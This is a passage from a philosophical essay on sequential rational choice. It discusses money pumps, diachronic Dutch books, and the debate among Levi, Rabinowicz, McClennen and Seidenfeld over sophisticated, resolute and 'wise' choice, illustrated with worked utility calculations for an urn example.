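If her confidence falls, the bookmaker buys back the $15 bet for $10, which by then seems to her a fair price or better. She loses $1 whatever happens. The philosopher Brian Skyrms showed that she still loses even if she foresees this, provided the bookmaker will make tomorrow's offer regardless and adds a small reward for each bet. Yet her beliefs today may be entirely sensible, since she has good reason to distrust the ones she will have tomorrow.

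Rabinowicz concludes that being open to exploitation does not by itself make someone irrational. But he acknowledges a difference, which he credits McClennen and Magnus Jiborn with emphasizing. Neither the agent with circular preferences nor the agent with the urn expects anything to go wrong with her mind, so neither can excuse her losses by saying that she distrusts her later self.

If Levi is right about control, McClennen is wrong to claim that the sophisticated agent chooses a dominated option. But a resolute agent would still avoid the fee, and by McClennen's pragmatic standard, having to pay it is a reason to look for a better method. Levi would have to explain why the agent should be content to keep paying it.

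### What if she could decide everything at the start?

Levi does accept some arguments from guaranteed losses. Suppose an agent thinks that A and B each have a probability of one half and cannot both be true, but gives "A or B" a probability of only three-quarters. By her own odds, she should be willing to pay $2 for a bet that pays $4 if A is true, and another $2 for the same bet on B. She should also be willing to sell, for $3, a bet that pays $4 if "A or B" is true. If she wins $4 on A or B, she owes it to the buyer, so she loses $1 whatever happens. In 2002, Levi thought this showed a fault in her, because someone offers her all three bets at once and she could refuse them all.

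Rabinowicz (2006), in *Levi on Money Pumps and Diachronic Dutch Books*, tries to remove the difference between the two cases. He supposes that the agent in the money pump could decide at the start how to respond to all three offers, and would then act on that decision. She never considers the offers together, however, and deals with each one when it comes. In this version she has the option of refusing everything, just as the agent with the three bets does, so if guaranteed losses count against the bettor, they should count against her too.

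Levi replied in the same volume that if the agent can choose the whole path but does not consider doing so, she is irrational for ignoring options she has. This is true whether or not those options are better than the one she takes, and whether the offers come all at once or one after another. On this view, the money pump shows a fault in how she deliberates and is no evidence against her circular preferences. Rabinowicz points out that the same reasoning undermines the argument about the three bets, which Levi had earlier accepted.

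In his 2014 paper, Rabinowicz answers that Levi demands too much, because almost any option has more detailed versions that nobody considers. He proposes two weaker requirements. The options an agent considers should cover everything she might do, and if she considers an option that others dominate, she should also consider at least one of those others. The agent in the money pump meets both requirements. She considers only whether to accept the current offer, and "refuse all three offers" does not dominate "accept this offer". Rabinowicz thinks money pumps support only the conditional advice that if someone decides things one at a time, she has a reason to avoid preferences that would make her lose money by doing so.

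Rabinowicz is right that nobody can consider every available option, but his requirements are too easy to meet. The agent knows that she is about to lose $3 and that she could prevent this with one decision now. She meets his second requirement only because she describes her choices so narrowly that she never compares them with the better option. It seems reasonable to expect her to look a little further when she can foresee the loss and prevent it so easily.

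This part of the exchange is also more favourable to McClennen than the rest. Once Rabinowicz supposes that the agent can settle her later choices in advance, Levi says she must consider doing so. If an agent at the urn had the same power, Levi's standard would require her to consider the safe plan, and she would then have no good reason to pay the fee.

### An ability or a requirement?

In his 2000 paper, Rabinowicz treats resoluteness as a form of self-control over time. People have it to different degrees, it tends to be stronger over short periods, and training can improve it. He thinks this ability is desirable but that rationality doesn't require it. The rational choice for an agent now depends on her present beliefs and values, including her beliefs about how far she can control her later choices. If she can't control them, she should take that into account.

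Rabinowicz compares her to a married couple who share their possessions. The wife ranks y above x and x above z, while her husband ranks z above y. A trader charges the wife to exchange x for y, then the husband to exchange y for z, then the wife to exchange z for x. The couple have paid three times to get back what they had, although neither has circular preferences or has done anything irrational. They would do better to coordinate, but Rabinowicz does not think that either is irrational for failing to.

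In *Money Pumps*, Sobel (2001) reaches a similar conclusion about an agent called George, whom Rabinowicz's money pump ruins. George would be safe if he were capable of resolute choice. Sobel thinks lacking this capacity is a misfortune but not a fault.

McClennen used a similar comparison between selves and separate people to argue for cooperation. Both philosophers think the parties do better if they coordinate, but they disagree about an agent who could coordinate with her later self and does not. The examples of the couple and of George do not settle that disagreement, because the couple decide independently and George lacks the capacity to coordinate.

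### Seidenfeld, Steele and feasible plans

The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld also held that a plan the agent will not carry out is not feasible and should play no part in judging her choices. In 1988 he took part in a debate about which axioms of expected utility theory to keep. According to the *Editors' Note* in *Economics and Philosophy*, McClennen wanted to give up independence, while Levi had proposed giving up ordering, the axiom that requires an agent's preferences to be complete. The economist Peter Hammond wanted to keep both. Seidenfeld argued that giving up independence leads to a kind of incoherence in sequences of choices, and that Levi's proposal does not.

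Given his view of feasibility, Seidenfeld could not base this argument on guaranteed losses. According to Rabinowicz's *Preference stability and substitution of indifferents*, Seidenfeld relied instead on the principle that if an agent would be indifferent between two things at a later choice point, replacing one with the other should not affect which courses of action are acceptable to her.

Rhoda illustrates how someone who violates independence comes into conflict with this principle. Once she has drawn a white ball, the gamble is worth about 1.65 to her, so she would be indifferent between it and some guaranteed sum between $1 million and $5 million. If that sum replaces the gamble, the plan of taking it after a white ball is worth 1 + (0.11)² × 0.65, or about 1.008, before the draw, whereas the gambling plan was worth 0.9901. Paying the fee is worth 0.995. A sophisticated Rhoda therefore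 pays the fee when a white ball would lead to the gamble but not when it would lead to the guaranteed sum, even though she would be indifferent between the two after drawing the ball.

A critic of independence can complain that the principle begs the question. Rhoda cares about how a prize combines with the other possible results of a plan, so two prizes that she values equally on their own may contribute differently to the plan. In his rejoinder to Hammond and McClennen, Seidenfeld tried to answer this complaint with a separate proof of the principle. A resolute Rhoda can instead avoid the principle by continuing to compare whole plans after the draw. When the ball is white, she is then not indifferent between the gamble and the guaranteed sum, so the principle does not apply. But this helps her only if she can in fact choose that way.

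In *What are the minimal requirements of rational choice?* (2010), the philosopher Katie Steele criticises Hammond's argument that anyone who values acts by their consequences, in sequences of choices as well as single ones, should accept the axioms of expected utility theory. She offers a related argument based on guaranteed losses, which she thinks achieves his aims better. For philosophers who deny that such losses matter, she turns to Seidenfeld's argument. She thinks it depends on how we model an agent's later choices between branches of the tree when the agent is indifferent between them, and that it is much more persuasive than others have thought. She also considers how one might still resist his conclusion. Levi's objection applies to her own argument too, because someone who counts only feasible options will see the guaranteed loss as another tax.

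McClennen contributed *Ordering and Independence*, a comment on Seidenfeld, to the 1988 debate. There is no known published reply by McClennen to Levi's point about control, but he could appeal to his argument that the agent has reason to change her disposition to reconsider. If she can change it now, changing it is one of her present options, even by Levi's test. Declining the fee and becoming someone who will take the million is better than paying, whatever happens. If she cannot change it, McClennen's advice does not help her at the urn, though it may still give her a reason to train herself for later choices.

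McClennen was less certain how such a change would work. Rabinowicz reports that in 1997 McClennen suggested that adopting a plan might alter the agent's preferences, might make it impossible for her to deviate, or might succeed because she has a further preference for being steadfast. He expected the right account to combine these ideas, but admitted, "I have not yet worked out an account that I find fully satisfactory". If adopting the plan makes deviation impossible, the agent controls the whole path, but she has no later choice in which to be resolute. On the other two accounts, she could still gamble at the white ball, so when she declines the fee she is relying on a prediction that she won't gamble.

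## Rabinowicz's alternative: wise choice

In *To Have One's Cake and Eat It, Too* (1995), Rabinowicz argues against McClennen and Machina that foresight and resoluteness can be compatible. An agent can predict her later choices, as a sophisticated agent does, and still allow that adopting a plan may change what she later prefers. Rabinowicz calls this wise choice, a general method based on the agent's predictions about whether she will keep to a plan. He returned to it in 1997 and again in 2020, when he presented it as a position between sophistication and resolution.

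### Why both assumptions have to go

Rabinowicz thinks sophisticated and resolute choice seem incompatible because sophisticated choice assumes separability and resolute choice assumes reduction to normal form. A wise agent makes neither assumption.

She has to drop both separability and reduction to normal form. If she kept separability, she could never expect a plan to affect her later preferences, so the safe plan would never be feasible for her. Reduction to normal form would require her to adopt the safe plan even when she knew she would abandon it.

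Either assumption can still hold for a particular person. Some people's plans don't affect their later choices. Someone who would keep to any plan she adopted can safely choose in the tree as she would at the machine. Rabinowicz argues that an agent should find out which kind of person she is before relying on either assumption.

A wise agent still uses foresight. A sophisticated agent makes a single prediction about what she will do at the white ball, but a wise agent predicts what she will do there if she has adopted the safe plan and, separately, what she will do if she has adopted the gambling plan.

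### The procedure

Rabinowicz summarised the method in 2000. The agent counts a plan as feasible only if she expects to carry it out once she has adopted it, and she adopts a feasible plan that leads to an outcome worth choosing. One can reconstruct this as four steps:

1. Take one of the plans that the decision tree allows, and suppose that she has adopted it.
2. Ask what she would then prefer, and do, at each later choice point that she could reach by following it.
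3. Discard the plan if she would abandon it at any of those points.
4. Repeat this for every other plan, then adopt the one she now likes best among those that are left.

The second step can be difficult in a long tree. Whether the agent would abandon a plan halfway through may depend on what she would do afterwards, but the plan covers only the choice points she reaches by following it. In his 2014 paper, Rabinowicz argues that an agent who makes all her decisions together but thinks she might deviate should choose a strategy instead. A strategy assigns a move to every choice point, including those she would reach only by deviating from it.

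### Wise choice at the urn

Rabinowicz's Swedish article *Om Seidenfelds kritik av sofistikerade brott mot oberoendeaxiomet* (1995) describes wise choice as foresight combined with a greater or lesser ability to adapt. Buchak's example of Rhoda can illustrate the difference this ability makes. Before the draw, Rhoda values the safe plan at 1, paying the fee at 0.995 and the gambling plan at 0.9901. If a white ball is drawn and she has made no plan, she values the gamble at about 0.65 more than the million.

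Suppose that adopting the safe plan can increase the value she places on the million once the white ball is drawn. If it adds 0.8, she will take the million, so she can carry out all three plans and adopts the safe one. If it adds nothing, she will gamble, so she discards the safe plan and pays the fee. The added value reflects a change in her later preference rather than an extra prize, so it does not affect how she ranks the plans before the draw.

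An agent may also adapt only when the temptation is small. Suppose the plan adds 0.3 to the utility of keeping to it, which is too little to outweigh a gamble for $5 million. But if the gamble pays only $2 million, and that sum has a utility of 1.4, the gamble is worth (10/11)² × 1.4, or about 1.16. This is only 0.16 more than the million, so she can keep to the safe plan.

| Added to the million by adopting the safe plan | Prize if the gamble wins | Gamble's lead without a plan | What she does at the white ball after adopting the safe plan | Her wise choice before the draw |
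|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | $5 million | 0.65 | takes the million | safe plan |
| 0 | $5 million | 0.65 | gambles | pay the fee |
| 0.3 | $5 million | 0.65 | gambles | pay the fee |
| 0.3 | $2 million | 0.16 | takes the million | safe plan |

The procedure sorts plans into those Rhoda will carry out and those she won't, but people are often unsure which is which. If she thinks there is a four in five chance that she will take the million after a white ball, declining the fee gives her a 0.002 chance of nothing and a 0.02 chance of $5 million. By her own formula this is worth (0.998)² + (0.02)², or about 0.996, which is slightly better than paying the fee. She should decline as long as the chance that she won't take the million is below about 29 per cent. She would therefore do better to treat her later choice as a chance event than to discard every plan she might abandon. This seems in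 the spirit of wise choice, though it goes beyond the procedure as Rabinowicz states it.

### When she would be indifferent

If adopting the plan made the million exactly as attractive as the gamble, Rhoda would have no reason to prefer either. In the Swedish article, Rabinowicz considers how a sophisticated agent should handle such ties. She could consider a separate version of the problem for each tied option, assuming in each that she will take that option. This assumes that she will follow a plan as long as she has no reason to depart from it. Alternatively, she could treat the tied options as equally likely.

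A wise agent faces the same question, and her answer can change what she does. If Rhoda assumes that she will follow the safe plan unless she has a reason not to, she declines to pay the fee. If she thinks she is equally likely to gamble or not, declining is worth only about 0.9925, so she pays it.

Ties also mattered in Rabinowicz's dispute with Seidenfeld. Seidenfeld claims to prove that a sophisticated agent must accept his principle about replacing a later option with one she likes equally well. His proof assumes that she uses backward induction to work out which plans are feasible, and that she chooses from any set of feasible plans by the same underlying ranking. Rabinowicz replies that the proof fails on both ways of handling ties. He also considers a looser test of feasibility, but thinks that someone who violates independence would then have no reason to accept the single-ranking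 assumption. Seidenfeld also assumes that the agent's preferences stay fixed throughout the tree, so his proof does not apply to a wise agent, whose preferences adapt.

In other cases, two courses of action lead to the same result. Suppose an agent facing Rabinowicz's persistent trader plans to accept the first two offers and refuse the third. After the first trade, she could instead refuse the second offer, accept it when the trader repeats it, and end up with the same box and the same amount of money. Rabinowicz notes that to follow her original plan exactly, she must care about how she reaches the result as well as what it is.

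### Wise before the draw, irrational after it

The two versions of the method differ slightly in what the agent has to predict. According to Verbeek, a plan is "performable" in the 1995 version if the agent will have no reason to deviate once she has started on it. In the 2000 version, the test is whether she expects to carry it out. The tests give different results for people who do not always act on their reasons. Rabinowicz says in 2000 that a wise agent need not expect her later decisions to be rational.

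This helps with the dilemma about changed and unchanged preferences. Even if Gustafsson is right that taking the million would be irrational, an agent can rationally decline the fee if she knows that she will take the million, perhaps out of stubbornness or because she loses her nerve.

The same feature makes wise choice less ambitious than McClennen's theory. Once the ball is white, the agent applies the procedure again, and the only plans left are to take the million or to gamble. She can carry out either, so she chooses whichever she now prefers. If her preference has adapted, she takes the million. Otherwise, under the procedure, she should gamble rather than act against her preference for the sake of her earlier plan.

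### Does it replace resoluteness?

Wise choice tells an agent when she can count on resoluteness, rather than replacing it. Rabinowicz says that it "makes room for resoluteness" but does not demand it, since a resolute person has more feasible plans to choose from. If McClennen's agent knows that she is resolute, she chooses wisely when she declines the fee.

The theories can still recommend different plans. If nobody offers the agent a way to skip the draw, McClennen's compromise gives her later self no reason to take the million. A wise agent adopts the safe plan anyway if her preference would adapt, because she ranks feasible plans by what she prefers at the start.

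Rabinowicz mentions another possible difference, in the case of the agent who fears brainwashing. Given her current beliefs, her best plan is to buy both of the bookmaker's bets and refuse to sell the larger one back. But her later, sceptical self would dislike the larger bet, so McClennen might tell her to buy only the small one. A wise agent would follow her current judgement and buy both if she could trust herself not to sell the larger one back.

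Verbeek's discussion suggests a deeper objection. He says that a sophisticated agent cannot perform the best plan because she is committed to separability, and that she could perform it if she ignored separability. If separability is a principle she has adopted, she could give it up, and it would be strange for her to pay the fee because she predicts she won't. If it merely describes how her preferences work, deciding to ignore it will not change them. Rabinowicz treats this as something for the agent to find out about herself. That seems right for most people, but it lets an agent excuse herself too easily. Someone who says "I know I'll gamble" may be reporting a fact about herself, or she may not have tried to resolve otherwise.

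### Can an agent make herself adaptable?

Some people need no special effort to keep to a plan. Etchart-Vincent retells Machina's story of a mother with one gift and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than give it to one of them outright. Abigail wins the toss, and Benjamin asks for another. The mother refuses, because he has already had his chance. Her preference after the toss takes account of that chance, so she isn't tempted to toss again. An agent whose preferences took account of the risks at the urn in the same way could predict that she would take the million, and could safely decline the fee.

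For other people, adapting may be difficult. Etchart-Vincent cites the philosopher Jon Elster's view that some states of mind arise only when we are not aiming at them. Nobody can fall asleep or be spontaneous by trying, and resoluteness may be similar. The psychiatrist George Ainslie, by contrast, argued that people control themselves with private rules. Each time someone breaks a rule, she finds it harder to believe she will keep it next time, so she has a reason to resist even a small temptation. This argument is more plausible for a habit such as drinking than for a single draw from an urn, which involves no later temptations.

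Etchart-Vincent cites experiments by Cubitt and colleagues (1998) and Busemeyer and colleagues (2000) in which participants tended to choose as separability requires and systematically departed from dynamic consistency. These results suggest that adaptation is not the usual response, though Etchart-Vincent cautions that such studies were still scarce in 2002. If the results are typical, a wise agent who knows nothing special about herself should be wary of planning to resist.

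Adopting a plan can even make it less attractive. According to Rabinowicz, Sobel argued that this could happen to someone with circular preferences. As she becomes surer that she will choose one option, the option she prefers to it may begin to look better. If this happened with every option, there might be no plan she could both adopt and carry out. Steps 1 to 4 would then leave her with nothing to choose, though she would still have to act.

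Would it be rational for her to make herself more adaptable if she could? In a single draw, she would gain only the fee. A lasting disposition could help her in many similar situations, but it might also hold her to plans that she ought to reconsider. Verbeek points out that we mostly don't choose our preferences, and that wishing for different ones may not be enough reason to change them. McClennen does not appear to have replied to wise choice in print, but wise choice is compatible with his argument that an agent has reason to change her disposition.

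### The agent who still pays

An agent who cannot adapt pays the fee that McClennen objected to, just as a sophisticated agent does. In the Swedish article, Rabinowicz accepts that sophisticated agents who violate independence sometimes choose dominated plans, turn down information and pay to restrict their later choices. He defends them much as Levi does, by arguing that the better plan was never open to them. This seems a good defence of the agent's decision before the draw.

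Rabinowicz also adapts a harder case from Seidenfeld, using the tree in which an orange ball pays nothing. The agent plans to gamble if she draws a white ball, but once she has drawn it she would prefer the sure million. Before the draw, she can pay a small fee to have the sure million removed, so that a white ball leaves her with a choice between the gamble and nothing. If she cannot keep to her plan unaided, she pays, but she will regret it whichever ball she draws. If the ball is orange, the fee has gained her nothing, and if it is white, she would rather have the million, or at least the gamble without the fee.

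Rabinowicz admits that this is troublesome but thinks the agent can perhaps live with it, since her regret may not last. If she gambles and wins, she has almost $5 million, whereas she would have taken the $1 million had she not paid. That is little comfort if the ball is orange or she loses the gamble. An agent who could adapt to her plan would gamble without paying the fee and have the same chance of winning.
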